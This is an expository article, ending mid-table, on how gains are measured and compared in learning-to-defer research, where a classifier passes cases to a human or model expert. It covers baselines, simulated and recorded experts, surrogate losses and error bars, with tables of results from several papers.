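# Effect sizes and statistical reliability in learning-to-defer research

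## What a learning-to-defer experiment measures

Learning to defer is a machine-learning method for dividing work between a model and an expert, usually a person but sometimes another model. For each case, the model either answers or passes the case to the expert. The aim is for the pair to make fewer errors, or cost less, than a model trained to work alone. Madras, Pitassi and Zemel (2017) named the method in *Predict Responsibly*, which extended rejection learning, an older approach in which a model may decline to answer for a fixed penalty and training ignores who handles the declined case or how well. Researchers often report improvements of a few percentage points or less, and the meaning of these improvements depends heavily on what they compared their system with.

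### One X-ray, two possible readers

*Who Should Predict?* (Mozannar, Lang and colleagues, 2023) uses the example of detecting pneumonia on chest X-rays. The classifier is a model that takes the image and outputs "pneumonia" or "no pneumonia", and the expert is a radiologist. A rejector, which can be a separate model or an extra output of the classifier, assigns each image to one of them before the radiologist has seen it. The one assigned the image gives the final answer alone. Coverage is the share of cases that the classifier answers, so at 70% coverage the radiologist reads 30 of every 100 images.

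The radiologist may also have the patient's medical records, which the classifier lacks, so more training images would not necessarily make the radiologist redundant. Scoring the classifier and radiologist together requires a correct label for every image, and that label has to come from someone other than the radiologist being tested. In the example of Mozannar and colleagues, a consensus of three or more radiologists could supply the label, and another radiologist acts as the expert.

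The pair can fail in two ways, and the team error adds them up:

team error = P(classifier wrong and case not deferred) + P(expert wrong and case deferred)

System accuracy is one minus this number. If consulting the expert carries a fee, the total also includes that fee, measured in errors, multiplied by the share of cases deferred. A fee of 0.05 means that twenty consultations add as much to the total as one wrong diagnosis. *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert* (Mozannar and Sontag, 2020) gives a more general form of the same quantity, with costs that can vary from case to case. *Beyond Augmented-Action Surrogates for Multi-Expert Learning-to-Defer* (Montreuil, Carlier and colleagues, 2026) starts from the same error count, extended to several experts.

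This sum excludes the classifier's mistakes on deferred images and the mistakes the radiologist would have made on images that were not deferred. A classifier can therefore do very badly on one kind of image without hurting the team's performance, provided the rejector sends those images to someone who reads them well.

Experimenters usually compute the expert's part from recorded or simulated answers, which assumes that the radiologist would answer a given image the same way regardless of the other images to be read. *Too Much of the Same* (2026) disputes this assumption for tasks where one diagnosis is rare. Deferral rules tend to send a disproportionate share of the rare class to the human, and a long run of similar cases may change how accurately the human judges them.

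### The ideal rule

Suppose that for one image the classifier's best guess has an 80% chance of being right and the radiologist has a 90% chance. Keeping the image costs 0.20 expected errors. Deferring it costs 0.10 plus the fee, so deferring pays as long as the fee is below 0.10. With no fee the ideal rule is to defer whenever the expert is more likely to be right than the classifier's best guess:

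defer if P(expert right | image) > P(classifier's best guess right | image)

Mozannar and Sontag proved that no other rule has a lower team error when the choice of classifier and rejector is unrestricted. *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (2026) extends the result to an expert whose reliability changes over time. Mozannar and Sontag defer when there is a tie, while Montreuil and colleagues let the classifier answer. This choice can change coverage but doesn't affect the expected error.

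*When Does Confidence-Based Cascade Deferral Suffice?* (2023), a study of passing cases from one model to another, gives the version with a fee. It also shows that the loss from a wrong deferral decision is proportional to the gap between the two error probabilities. In the example above, with no fee, wrongly keeping the image raises the probability of an error by 0.10. When the classifier and radiologist are about equally accurate, the rejector's decisions have almost no effect on the error rate.

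The most that deferral can add to a given classifier is the expert's advantage averaged over all cases, counting zero wherever the expert has none. If a radiologist is 10 percentage points better than the classifier on a fifth of the images and no better on the rest, flawless deferral adds 2 points. A small gain therefore does not always mean that the method is weak.

### Why training needs a surrogate loss

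Nobody knows these probabilities in advance, so the system has to learn from examples. It is hard to find the classifier and rejector that make the fewest team errors on the training set. Gradient descent, the standard way to train neural networks, works by following slopes, but the error count is flat almost everywhere and then jumps, because a tiny change to one weight usually changes no answers. Searching directly doesn't solve the problem in general either. Mozannar and colleagues studied the simplest case, a linear classifier with a linear rejector, and assumed that a pair with zero error exists. They proved that if NP and RP differ, as complexity theorists widely believe, no efficient algorithm is guaranteed to find a pair with an error rate noticeably below 50%.

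Researchers therefore minimise a surrogate loss, a smooth function that stands in for the error count. A common one is the cross-entropy deferral loss of Mozannar and Sontag, which treats "defer" as an extra class alongside the diagnoses. It is consistent, meaning that minimising it over all possible functions would yield the ideal rule. This guarantee does not apply when the search is limited to, say, linear models, or when the training set is finite. So two papers can aim at the same ideal rule and report different accuracies because their surrogates behave differently in training.

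### Two baselines without joint training

The ideal rule uses the most accurate classifier possible, which is also the goal of ordinary training that doesn't involve a radiologist. Building the system in pieces is therefore reasonable, and there are two common ways to do it.

With a confidence threshold, the classifier is trained alone and defers when its confidence is low. Madras and colleagues implemented this with two cut-offs on the predicted probability and deferred every case in between. They also proved that rejection learning and learning to defer have equivalent objectives if the expert's loss is the same on every case, but real experts do worse on some cases than others. In their example, a model may be unsure about a form of melanoma without pigment, but it should still answer if the doctor is even worse at recognising it.

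A confidence comparison adds a second model that predicts how reliable the expert is on each case, and defers when the expert seems more likely than the classifier to be right. The method goes back to *The Algorithmic Automation Problem* (Raghu, Blumer and colleagues, 2019), which estimated the algorithm's and the doctors' error on individual retinal photographs and ranked the photographs by the difference. Mozannar and colleagues recommend it as the first method to try on a new problem. *Density-Ratio Losses for Post-Hoc Learning to Defer* (2026) also builds the system in stages, adding deferral to a fixed classifier.

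The size of a reported gain depends on which of these two baselines is used. In a chest X-ray experiment with simulated radiologists, Mozannar and Sontag's joint method beat the confidence threshold by about twice as much as it beat the confidence comparison. The two baselines performed alike only when the simulated radiologist was equally accurate on all images.

### What joint training could add

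Joint training fits the classifier and the deferral rule together to a team objective. It should have an advantage when the classifier cannot predict every case well. Mozannar and Sontag give a toy case with two groups of patients, an expert who is perfect on the larger group, and a classifier limited to a straight boundary. A classifier trained alone compromises between the groups and probably fits neither well, whereas joint training can fit it to the smaller group, leaving the larger one to the expert. In the loss function that Wilder, Horvitz and Kamar (2020) describe in *Learning to Complement Humans*, the classifier's own prediction on a case counts for less as the probability of asking the human about it rises, so training shifts towards the cases the classifier will keep. Joint training can also help when data are scarce, because the classifier would need many examples to learn a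 complicated boundary that the expert already knows.

Charusaie, Mozannar and colleagues (2022), in *Sample Efficient Learning of Predictors that Complement Humans*, bound the benefit of joint training over training in separate stages for yes-or-no tasks. They measure the richness of a family of models by its VC dimension, the largest number of points that the family can label in every possible way. For any family of classifiers with VC dimension d, there is some combination of data and expert for which training in stages raises team error by at least 1/(d + 1). That is 10 percentage points when d = 9 and 0.1 when d = 999. For well-chosen families, the increase is at most the rejector's VC dimension divided by d. These bounds describe worst cases, but they agree with the intuition that a richer classifier has less to gain from information about the expert. In an experiment in *Learning Complementary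 Policies for Human-AI Teams* (2023), the team's advantage over the algorithm alone was also larger when the model had two units and shrank as its capacity grew.

Separate training can even outperform joint training. Joint training in its basic form needs images with both a correct label and the radiologist's answer, while a separately trained classifier can learn from every labelled image. Charusaie and colleagues show that this can give separate training the better error guarantee when expert answers are scarce.

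Montreuil and colleagues tested this directly on Fashion-MNIST, a set of small pictures of clothing, with simulated experts. When the classifier and the expert model had separate networks, mean system accuracy differed by less than 0.1 percentage points between training them together and training them one after the other. Theory predicts this near-tie because their loss splits into a classifier part and an expert part, so both schedules have the same optimum. Sharing one network raised accuracy by 0.3 to 0.5 points over separate networks trained together. They attribute this gain to the shared features, whereas the benefit in the toy case comes from the classifier leaving some inputs to the expert.

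### Four meanings of "gain"

In a hypothetical test set of 1,000 X-rays, a jointly trained team has 70% coverage, so the classifier answers 700 images. It gets 24 wrong, and the radiologist answers the other 300 and gets 46 wrong. The team error is 0.024 + 0.046 = 0.070, so the team is right on 930 images.

| Comparison | Right out of 1,000 | Gain of the team |
|---|---|---|
| The team's own classifier, answering every image | 840 | 9.0 points |
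| The radiologist, reading every image | 870 | 6.0 points |
| The better of the radiologist and a classifier trained to work alone (here the classifier) | 900 | 3.0 points |
| A separately trained classifier with a confidence comparison | 925 | 0.5 points |

All four gains are correct, but the 9-point gain overstates the team's benefit, because 136 of its classifier's 160 errors fall on the 300 deferred images, which joint training puts little weight on classifying correctly. "The classifier alone" should mean a classifier trained to work alone, and the gain over that classifier is 3 points. The two comparisons can differ much more. When Montreuil and colleagues tested several surrogates on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs, with 32 simulated experts, one reached a system accuracy of 78.3%, which was 10.3 points above the team's own classifier and 12.5 points below a classifier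 trained alone.

The 3-point gain helps in deciding whether to deploy the pair at all. It does not show whether the team objective contributed anything, since any sensible deferral rule might have achieved most of the gain. Only a comparison with a separately trained classifier plus a deferral rule isolates that contribution, and only if both systems use the same data, the same size of model and equally careful tuning. The rule should also use the expert's record. Suppose a plain confidence threshold gets 915 images right. The gain over it would be 1.5 points, but one point of that would come from modelling the radiologist at all. The remaining half point is five images, a difference that chance in the choice of test images could easily produce.

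The study by Raghu and colleagues has the same structure with real doctors. On retinal photographs, the doctors' error rate was about 5.5% and the algorithm's was 4%. Dividing the photographs between them reduced the error rate to roughly 3.5%, about 2 percentage points below the doctors' rate but only about half a point below the algorithm's. Some of the improvement came from using the doctors' freed time to get more opinions on each remaining photograph. None of it came from joint training, because the algorithm was trained separately and kept fixed.

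Broader research on human–AI collaboration has names for two of these comparisons. *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (2024) calls it human augmentation when the combination beats the human alone, and human–AI synergy when it beats both the human alone and the AI alone. The two comparisons can give results with opposite signs. *AutoAnalysis* (2026), an updated meta-analysis by the same group, found an average advantage of 0.53 over humans alone, across 1,955 effect sizes, and an average deficit of 0.35 against the better of the two, across 171. These figures are standardised mean differences (roughly, the gap divided by the spread of individual results), not percentage points. In much of this research, a person decides after seeing the AI's suggestion, so the averages are a poor guide to what deferral achieves.

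### Points, percentages and error bars

A percentage point is the difference between two percentages. Going from 92.5% to 93.0% accuracy is a gain of 0.5 points. It also cuts the error rate from 7.5% to 7.0%, a relative reduction of 6.7%, so "0.5 points more accurate" and "6.7% fewer errors" describe the same five images. A half-point gain is a larger relative reduction when the starting error rate is lower. In the retinal study, the drop from 4% to 3.5% is a relative reduction of 12.5%.

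Most papers train several times with different seeds, the numbers that fix the random parts of a run, and report an average followed by a ± value. That value can be either the standard deviation or the standard error. The standard deviation measures how far single runs typically fall from their average, and it does not shrink systematically as runs are added. The standard error measures how uncertain the average is. For independent runs, it equals the standard deviation divided by the square root of the number of runs, so four times as many runs halve it.

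Montreuil and colleagues report 95.93% ± 0.25 points for one system over four seeds, and state that the ± is a standard deviation. With four seeds, the standard error is half that, about 0.13 points. NeurIPS, where the paper appeared, asks authors in its checklist to make clear which of the two they report, since a reader who mistakes one for the other will misjudge a half-point gain. Neither number includes the uncertainty from the test set, because all four runs used the same test images.

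## Gains reported with simulated experts

Answers from real experts are expensive to collect, so researchers often simulate the expert with a rule that returns either the correct label or another one, with probabilities they choose. They can do this for any labelled dataset and make the expert as strong or as weak as they like. By choosing the expert's strength, they also determine how much deferral can help before they train anything.

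### Two designs and the gain they allow

Mozannar and Sontag simulated experts using both common designs. For CIFAR-10, whose photographs fall into ten classes, their expert was perfect on the first k classes and guessed at random among all ten on the rest. With k = 5, this expert gets 55% of images right. Their second design split cases into two groups, and the expert was right with probability p in one and q in the other. For chest X-rays, the groups were images with and without support devices such as pacemakers, because a patient with a device may have a medical history that the expert knows. For tweets, the groups depended on whether a language model classed the tweet as African-American English.

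Deferral can only correct cases that the classifier gets wrong, and only if the expert gets them right. For a fixed classifier, this gives an upper limit:

largest possible gain = classifier's error rate × expert's accuracy on the classifier's errors

In the first design, the expert's accuracy on the classifier's errors is 0.1 + 0.09k if those errors are spread evenly across the ten classes. In the second design, it is sp + (1 − s)q, where s is the share of the classifier's errors that fall in the first group.

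Mozannar and Sontag's CIFAR-10 classifier labeled 90.47% of test images correctly. The table shows the calculated limit alongside the gains over that classifier, which are calculated from their published accuracies.

| k | Largest possible gain (points) | Gain of confidence comparison | Gain of joint training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.8 | 0.0 | 0.5 |
| 3 | 3.5 | 0.2 | 1.5 |
| 5 | 5.2 | 2.1 | 3.2 |
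| 7 | 7.0 | 5.0 | 6.6 |
| 9 | 8.7 | 7.6 | 8.5 |

The gain from joint training rose from half a point to 8.5 points only because the expert knew more classes. Joint training and the confidence comparison never differed by more than 1.9 points, however many classes the expert knew. The limit is approximate because the errors may not be evenly distributed and joint training changes the classifier.

A weak classifier also leaves more room for a gain. Mozannar and Sontag deliberately weakened theirs by using a smaller network and no data augmentation (extra training on altered copies of the images). They note that this type of network can reach 96.2% accuracy. At that level, the limit for k = 5 falls from 5.2 points to 2.1.

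To use an expert who is perfect on only some classes, the rejector has to recognise which images belong to those classes, which is close to the original task. Mozannar and Sontag tried a rejector that learned to recognise the first k classes and deferred every image it assigned to them. With k = 5, it reached 90.64% accuracy, barely above the classifier alone, because the expert had only a 10% chance of being right on each image deferred by mistake. Deferral helps most when the classifier is uncertain between two classes that the expert always gets right, such as cat and dog.

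Some researchers openly tune the strength of their simulated experts. *Learning To Defer To A Population With Limited Demonstrations* (2025) uses ten, each perfect on its own set of classes, and explains that balancing their strength is critical because a system rarely defers to experts who are too weak, while nearly perfect ones make the classifier redundant. This is a sensible way to test deferral, but the size of the resulting gain is a poor guide to what a real expert would add.

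### Joint training against a confidence comparison

Mozannar and Sontag report that joint training beat the confidence comparison on CIFAR-10 by 1.01 points, averaged over k. Their loss has a setting, α, that controls how strongly the classifier must also fit the images that the expert gets right. Averaging the accuracies in their table gives a gain of 0.99 points for α = 0.5 but only 0.45 for α = 1, so about half of the gain depends on choosing the better setting. The consistency guarantee applies only to α = 1. Mozannar and Sontag give a single accuracy for each k, without an error bar.

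On CIFAR-100, the simulated expert was right 94% of the time on the first k of the 100 classes and guessed on the rest. Mozannar and Sontag report an average gain of 1.60 points for k from 30 to 90. Their table gives 1.65 for that range, and the average falls to 1.17 over all ten values of k because the two methods were nearly tied at 10, 20 and 100.

For k from 30 to 90, the joint system also deferred more images to the expert, an average of 33% compared with 18% for the confidence comparison. The experiment did not penalize consulting the expert. With a penalty of 0.11 errors per consultation, the extra deferrals would have cancelled the gain.

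The same effect was larger when training data were scarce. With 2,000 training images and k = 5, joint training reached 70.12% and the confidence comparison 62.33%. Mozannar and Sontag give the gain as 7.89 points, although the two accuracies differ by 7.79. They attribute it to the confidence comparison having to train two networks on the same few images. The joint system deferred 64% of the images and the confidence comparison 27%, and in both systems the expert was right on about 70% of the images it received. Joint training therefore gained mainly by deferring more images when its own classifier was poor. Counting each consultation as 0.21 errors would have removed the advantage. With all 50,000 training images, the gain at k = 5 was 0.9 points for the same setting of α.

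For hate speech, they classified tweets as hateful, offensive or neither, and repeated the experiment on five random splits of the data. The most quoted result is 92.91% for joint training against 92.42% for the confidence comparison, with an expert who was right on 75% of tweets in African-American English and 90% of other tweets. This was the best of three simulated experts:

| Accuracy on African-American English / other tweets | Joint training | Confidence comparison | Gain (points) | Rule that knows p, q and the group |
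|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% / 90% | 93.36 | 93.22 | 0.14 | 93.57 |
| 75% / 90% | 92.91 | 92.42 | 0.49 | 93.22 |
| 90% / 75% | 90.42 | 90.60 | −0.18 | 91.09 |

The average gain is 0.15 points. The last column comes from a separately trained classifier combined with a rule that uses the expert's true accuracy on every tweet. That rule beat the confidence comparison by only 0.35 to 0.80 points, so this task left little room for a better method. Mozannar and Sontag describe the two methods as similar on this task.

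Their largest average gain came from artificial data resembling the toy case of two patient groups. In each of 200 trials, they drew two groups of points at random and gave the expert the best possible straight boundary for one group. The classifier and rejector were also limited to straight boundaries. Joint training beat the confidence comparison by 6.39 points, with a 95% interval from 3.71 to 9.06. It also matched a reference system that was given the group of each training point, with a difference of 0.22 points and an interval from −1.71 to 2.15.

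This gain required α = 0, which makes the classifier ignore the points that the expert gets right. With α at 0.5 or 1, joint training only matched the confidence comparison, because the classifier was still trained to fit both groups. The result is good evidence that joint training can help a classifier too simple for its task, but it provides little evidence about a large network that can fit both groups.

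### Chest X-rays and AU-ROC

For chest X-rays, Mozannar and Sontag measured AU-ROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. AU-ROC is the probability that a system gives a higher score to a randomly chosen X-ray with the condition than to a randomly chosen one without it. Random scoring gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. A difference of 0.01 in AU-ROC is not one percentage point of accuracy, and the two measures can rank methods differently. In this experiment, a plain confidence threshold had the best accuracy on the X-rays the classifier did not defer, but not the best AU-ROC.

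The data came from CheXpert, a collection of over 224,000 radiographs with labels extracted automatically from radiology reports. Mozannar and Sontag treated five findings as separate yes-or-no tasks and varied the expert's accuracy on radiographs with support devices (p) and without them (q). Each entry in the table gives two gains over the confidence baseline. The first averages the AU-ROC difference over all levels of coverage, and the second compares each method at its own best coverage.

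| q / p | Enlarged heart | Lung fluid (edema) | Consolidation | Collapsed lung tissue | Fluid around the lungs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 / 0.7 | 0.032; 0.002 | 0.015; 0.007 | 0.015; 0.007 | 0.017; 0.007 | 0.007; 0.007 |
| 0.5 / 0.9 | 0.032; 0.014 | 0.026; 0.024 | 0.010; 0.015 | 0.016; 0.026 | 0.012; 0.004 |
| 0.5 / 1.0 | 0.022; 0.029 | 0.013; 0.019 | 0.007; 0.012 | 0.013; 0.020 | 0.010; 0.012 |
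| 0.7 / 0.7 | 0.024; 0.005 | 0.011; 0.010 | 0.011; 0.009 | 0.006; 0.008 | 0.001; 0.003 |
| 0.7 / 0.9 | 0.032; 0.024 | 0.010; 0.010 | 0.007; 0.017 | 0.014; 0.017 | 0.010; 0.006 |
| 0.7 / 1.0 | 0.027; 0.042 | 0.016; 0.027 | 0.007; 0.019 | 0.013; 0.022 | 0.014; 0.027 |
| 0.8 / 1.0 | 0.017; 0.023 | 0.011; 0.012 | 0.001; 0.007 | 0.012; 0.009 | 0.010; 0.018 |

All 70 differences favour joint training. The first kind of gain averages 0.014 and the second 0.015. Mozannar and Sontag write that the gain grows as p and q move apart. The second kind of gain follows this pattern when q stays at 0.5 or 0.7 and p rises. With q = 0.7, its average over the five findings rises from 0.007 to 0.015 to 0.027. The first kind does not follow the pattern.

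In the row where q and p are both 0.7, the expert is equally accurate on every X-ray, so there is nothing to learn about where the expert is strong. Joint training still gained 0.011 on average over the first measure. Some of the advantage in the other rows may therefore come from something other than adapting to the expert, such as differences in how the two systems were trained, or α, which Mozannar and Sontag chose separately for each finding on validation data.

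### The same expert and baseline, three years later

In 2023, Mozannar and colleagues used these designs again to test two new methods. The first was a surrogate loss for data on which some available classifier-rejector pair makes no errors. Fully minimising this loss is guaranteed to find such a pair, while minimising the older cross-entropy loss is not. The second was a mixed-integer linear program, an exact but slow search for the linear classifier and rejector with the fewest training errors.

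They built artificial data to suit these methods. One random straight boundary determined the correct labels, and another determined where to defer. In the region to defer, the labels were coin flips that no classifier could predict but the expert knew. On data without noise, the new loss reached 97.9% in their summary table, against 91.8% for the confidence comparison. An older loss based on the work of Madras and colleagues reached 99.2%, although it had one of the lowest scores on noisy data.

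With noise added and 1,000 examples, the lowest possible error was 7.5%. The new loss had an error of 17.8%, 3.6 points lower than the best older method's 21.4%, and the exact search reached 11.2%. Much of the new loss's remaining error therefore came from the difficulty of finding a good linear pair, which the paper's hardness proof describes.

On CIFAR-10, they reused the expert who is perfect on the first k classes and trained a small three-layer network. The new loss beat the second-best method by 0.8 points on average over k, and by 2.8 points at most. They repeated each experiment five times with different data splits.

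Their results for k = 5 show how much a gain can depend on how well the baseline works:

| Method | System accuracy, k = 5 |
|---|---|
| New loss | 79.5% |
| One-vs-all loss (a separate yes-or-no output for each class and for deferral) | 78.6% |
| Cross-entropy deferral loss of 2020 | 78.5% |
| Confidence threshold | 74.7% |
| Confidence comparison | 62.1% |

In the 2023 experiment, the cross-entropy loss beat the confidence comparison by 16.4 points. In the 2020 experiment, which used the same simulated expert, it beat the same kind of baseline by only about 1 point. The networks were very different, but that alone is not a satisfying explanation. The confidence comparison did much worse in 2023 than a threshold that ignores the expert, so its separate model of the expert probably misjudged when the expert would be right. The new loss's 17.4-point gain over this baseline mostly reflects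 that failure, so its 0.9-point gain over the next-best method is more informative.

### Thirty-two experts who add nothing

The choice of comparison matters even more with several experts. Montreuil and colleagues gave CIFAR-10 systems 8, 16 or 32 simulated experts. The first was right on 70% of images, the next on 69%, and so on down to 39% for the last of the 32. For each image, a single random draw decided which experts were right, so whenever a weaker expert was right, every stronger one was too. A perfect system would therefore defer only to the first expert, and adding more should change nothing.

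Their new loss gives each expert a separate output, so that experts and classes do not compete for a shared total. They compared it with the cross-entropy loss of Mozannar and Sontag, extended to several experts, and with a classifier trained alone. Accuracies are averages over four seeds:

| Experts | New loss | Classifier alone | Older loss | Gain over classifier (points) | Gain over older loss (points) |
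|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 91.8% | 91.0% | 81.5% | 0.8 | 10.3 |
| 16 | 91.9% | 91.1% | 79.0% | 0.8 | 12.9 |
| 32 | 91.9% | 90.8% | 71.2% | 1.1 | 20.7 |

The older loss fails because it rewards every correct answer separately. The model has one output per class and one per expert, and these outputs sum to 100%. For each training image, the loss pushes up the output for the true class and the output for every expert who was right. With 32 experts, all of them are right on 39% of the images, and each of those images produces 33 pushes, 32 of them towards deferring. On the 30% of images where every expert is wrong, the only push is towards the true class.

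In theory this should not change the decision. At the optimum, the loss divides every probability by the same number, one plus the sum of the experts' accuracies, so the largest output stays the largest. But the differences between outputs shrink as experts are added. Suppose the classifier could be 95% sure of an image, while the best expert has a 70% chance of being right. With 8 experts, the two outputs would be 15.0% and 11.1%. With 32, they would be 5.2% and 3.8%, so a much smaller training error can reverse their order.

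In the trained systems, coverage under the older loss fell from 53% with 8 experts to 31% with 32, so the 32-expert system sent most images to experts who were much less accurate than its own classifier. Montreuil and colleagues describe this result as consistent with their explanation. In a separate experiment with linear models, they measured the older loss's curvature, or how sharply its slope changes. The curvature rose as the number of experts increased from one to four, then levelled off at 1.12, far below the theoretical maximum of 16.5 for 32 experts. The mechanism is real, but its strength in practice is hard to predict from the formula.

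Bad deferral by the older system accounts for 16.0 of the 20.7 points, since its classifier would have been right on 87.2% of images if it had never deferred. Its weaker classifier accounts for another 3.6 points. Only the remaining 1.1 points are an improvement over using no experts.

Even those 1.1 points may have little to do with the new loss. Since the experts are equally accurate on every image, the ideal rule is to defer to the first one whenever the classifier is less than 70% sure. This rule is an ordinary confidence threshold, which the experiment did not test. There is also no evidence that the benefit grew with 32 experts. The new system's accuracy hardly changed, while the classifier trained alone, which never uses the experts, happened to score 0.3 points lower in that batch of runs than in the previous one.

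Montreuil and colleagues found very different gaps between the same two losses when they used other experts. On Fashion-MNIST, they used eight specialists, each 90% accurate on two to four kinds of clothing and 10% accurate on the rest, and then added exact copies to make 16 and 32. The new loss scored 2.2 to 3.4 points higher than the older one, depending on the network and the number of copies. With artificial data, linear models and 24 nested experts, it scored 34.7 points higher. In another artificial test, with two experts, the new loss and two of the other older losses all scored 87.5%.

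They also replaced the simulated rules with five trained models as experts, on a task of predicting forest type from map data. Over four seeds, the new loss reached 93.4%, against 92.9% for a classifier trained alone and 90.8% for the best older loss. But the classifier trained with the new loss would have reached 94.1% if it had answered every case itself. Training with experts seems to have improved the classifier by 1.2 points, and deferring to them then lost 0.7 points, which left the overall gain of 0.5.

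### Experts who get tired

Most simulated experts have the same accuracy throughout a session. *Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation* (Zhang, Rosewarne and colleagues, 2026) instead makes accuracy depend on how many cases the expert has already handled. On CIFAR-100, the simulated expert started at 70–90% accuracy, rose briefly to a peak of 80–100%, and then declined towards 40–50% over a session of up to 200 images. The paper's system, FALCON, counts the deferred images and uses that count in each decision.

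FALCON beat the best of four older methods by 3.0 points on CIFAR-100 and by 0.9 to 1.5 points on three other image datasets, averaged over three seeds. These points measure the area under the accuracy–coverage curve, roughly the average accuracy over all levels of coverage. With every method trained and tested on one fatigue pattern at a time, the gain on CIFAR-100 was 0.8 points for an expert who stayed accurate, 3.8 for normal fatigue and 5.0 for rapid fatigue. Without that extra training, the corresponding gains were 2.5, 4.6 and 4.2 points.

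The older methods assume that the expert never changes, so a simulator with strong fatigue puts them at a disadvantage by design. This does not make the idea wrong, since real radiologists do tire. Zhang and colleagues also ran a test using a published curve in which mammogram readers' recall (the share of abnormal cases they catch) fell from 78% to 66% over 100 readings, and FALCON again came first. But the answers were still simulated, and the size of the gain depends on how much fatigue is simulated. When the simulated expert stayed accurate, no mixture of human and AI did better than using one of them alone. That expert's accuracy was always above 80%, while the classifier was right on only 65% of images, so the obvious policy was to defer every image to the expert.

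Some recent papers claim no gain in accuracy. *Mastering Multiple-Expert Routing* (2025) introduces losses with stronger theoretical guarantees and tests them with simulated experts who are accurate on different blocks of classes. Over five runs, system accuracy was comparable to that of older methods, although the system deferred considerably more often with the new loss when the classifier and deferral rule were trained together. *Learning To Defer To A Population With Limited Demonstrations* generates missing expert labels from a handful of past decisions per expert, aiming to perform nearly as well as a system trained on all the true labels. This comparison measures how well the method reduces the need for expert labels, but it doesn't measure how much deferral improves performance.

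### The gains by comparison

Gains are in percentage points of system accuracy unless marked otherwise. An asterisk marks a difference calculated from published accuracies.

| Study and task | Simulated expert | Gain | Runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Over a confidence comparison** | | | |
| Mozannar and Sontag, CIFAR-10 | Perfect on first k of 10 classes | 1.01 on average | One value per k |
| Same, 2,000 training images | k = 5 | 7.79* (reported as 7.89) | One value |
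| Same authors, CIFAR-100 | 94% right on first k of 100 classes | 1.60 for k from 30 to 90; 1.17* for all k | One value per k |
| Same authors, hate speech | Accuracy depends on dialect | −0.18 to 0.49* | 5 splits |
| Same authors, Gaussian data | Best straight boundary for one group | 6.39 (3.71 to 9.06) | 200 trials |
| Same authors, chest X-rays | Accuracy depends on support devices | 0.001 to 0.032 AU-ROC, averaged over coverage | 10 expert draws |
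| Mozannar and colleagues, CIFAR-10 | Perfect on first 5 classes | 17.4* | 5 splits |
| **Over the best competing method** | | | |
| Mozannar and colleagues, CIFAR-10 | Perfect on first k classes | 0.8 on average, 2.8 at most | 5 splits |
| Same authors, noisy artificial data | 10% errors where deferral is best, 40% elsewhere | 3.6* | 10 trials |
| Montreuil and colleagues, CIFAR-10 | 32 nested experts | 3.9* over the best older loss | 4 seeds |
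| Zhang and colleagues, four image datasets | Accuracy falls with workload | 0.9 to 3.0* in area under the curve | 3 seeds |
| *Mastering Multiple-Expert Routing* | Accurate on blocks of classes | Comparable accuracy | 5 runs |
| **Over the cross-entropy loss of 2020** | | | |
| Montreuil and colleagues, CIFAR-10 | 8 to 32 nested experts | 10.3 to 20.7* | 4 seeds |
| Same authors, Fashion-MNIST | 8 specialists and their copies | 2.2 to 3.4* | 4 seeds |
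| Same authors, artificial data | 24 nested experts | 34.7* | 3 seeds |
| **Over a classifier trained alone** | | | |
| Mozannar and Sontag, CIFAR-10 | Perfect on first k classes, k from 1 to 9 | 0.5 to 8.5* | One value per k |
| Montreuil and colleagues, CIFAR-10 | 8 to 32 nested experts | 0.8 to 1.1 | 4 seeds |
| Same authors, forest types | 5 trained models | 0.5 | 4 seeds |

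## Gains reported with recorded human answers

Some datasets contain answers from real people, which researchers can use in place of a simulated expert. When the rejector defers an image, the program looks up an answer that someone previously gave for that image and scores it against the correct label. The advantage over simulation is that researchers don't decide where the expert is strong. Human mistakes occur on the images that people actually find hard, and these are often hard for the classifier too, which leaves less room for a gain.

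### Turning stored labels into an expert

CIFAR-10H contains answers from 2,571 crowd workers for the 10,000 test images of CIFAR-10. Each worker labelled 200 images, so each image has about 51 answers. Bary, Macq and Petit (2025) report in *No Need for "Learning" to Defer?* that the workers' average accuracy was 94.9%, with a standard deviation of 5.3 points between workers.

No worker labelled more than 2% of the images, so researchers have to combine many people's answers to form one expert. Mozannar and Sontag drew one of the fifty or so answers at random for each image. Over 100 repetitions, this "average annotator" was right on 95.22% of images, with a standard deviation of 0.18 points. That standard deviation measures only the random variation from drawing answers. The accuracy could change by several points if one particular worker labelled every image.

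Pooling also hides differences in what individual annotators are good at. If one annotator confuses cats with dogs and another confuses deer with horses, the average annotator makes both mistakes at a moderate rate. A rejector can still learn which classes people find harder, but the differences are modest. The average annotator was right on 91.0% of cats and 97.8% of horses, whereas the simulated experts on CIFAR-10 were perfect on some classes and guessed on the others.

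Using recorded answers also assumes that a worker's accuracy stays constant. *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* checked this by comparing each worker's first 100 answers with their last 100. Accuracy fell by more than 10 points for only 18 workers in this dataset, or under 1%. The paper then used three of those 18 as its experts because their accuracy changed in clear patterns. Its experiments therefore test how well drift can be handled, but they don't show how often it matters.

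The source of the correct label matters too. For CIFAR-10H, it is the original CIFAR-10 label, which the crowd workers had no part in choosing. In some other datasets, several people label each case and their consensus becomes the correct label. One of them is then picked at random to play the expert, so the expert has helped decide which label is correct.

Grading an annotator against their own group's consensus can inflate the expert's score. Suppose three annotators judge whether a tweet is hateful, and each independently has an 80% chance of being right. An equally skilled fourth annotator would agree with their majority 73.8% of the time. One of the original three would agree with it 84.0% of the time, about 10 points more, because a member of the group is outvoted only when both of the others disagree with them. This inflation makes deferral look better relative to using the classifier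 alone. When two deferral methods use the same expert, it raises both scores, but it raises the score of the method that defers more cases by more.

### The 2020 experiment on CIFAR-10H

Mozannar and Sontag used CIFAR-10H to study a common practical problem, having human answers for only a small part of the data. The 50,000 CIFAR-10 training images had correct labels but no human answers. For each of ten random splits, they used 5,000 of the 10,000 test images, with their human answers, for training and the other 5,000 for testing.

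For their best system, they first trained a model on the 5,000 images to predict whether the expert would be wrong. They used its predictions to fill in the missing information about the expert for the other 50,000 images, then trained the system on all the images with the cross-entropy deferral loss. A simpler version trained on the 50,000 images first, then learned to defer from the 5,000. For the confidence comparison, they trained a classifier on the 50,000 images and a separate model of the expert on the 5,000.

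| Method | System accuracy | Coverage | Classifier's accuracy on images it kept | Expert's accuracy on deferred images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deferral loss with filled-in expert information | 96.29 ± 0.25 | 51.7% | 99.2% | 93.2%* |
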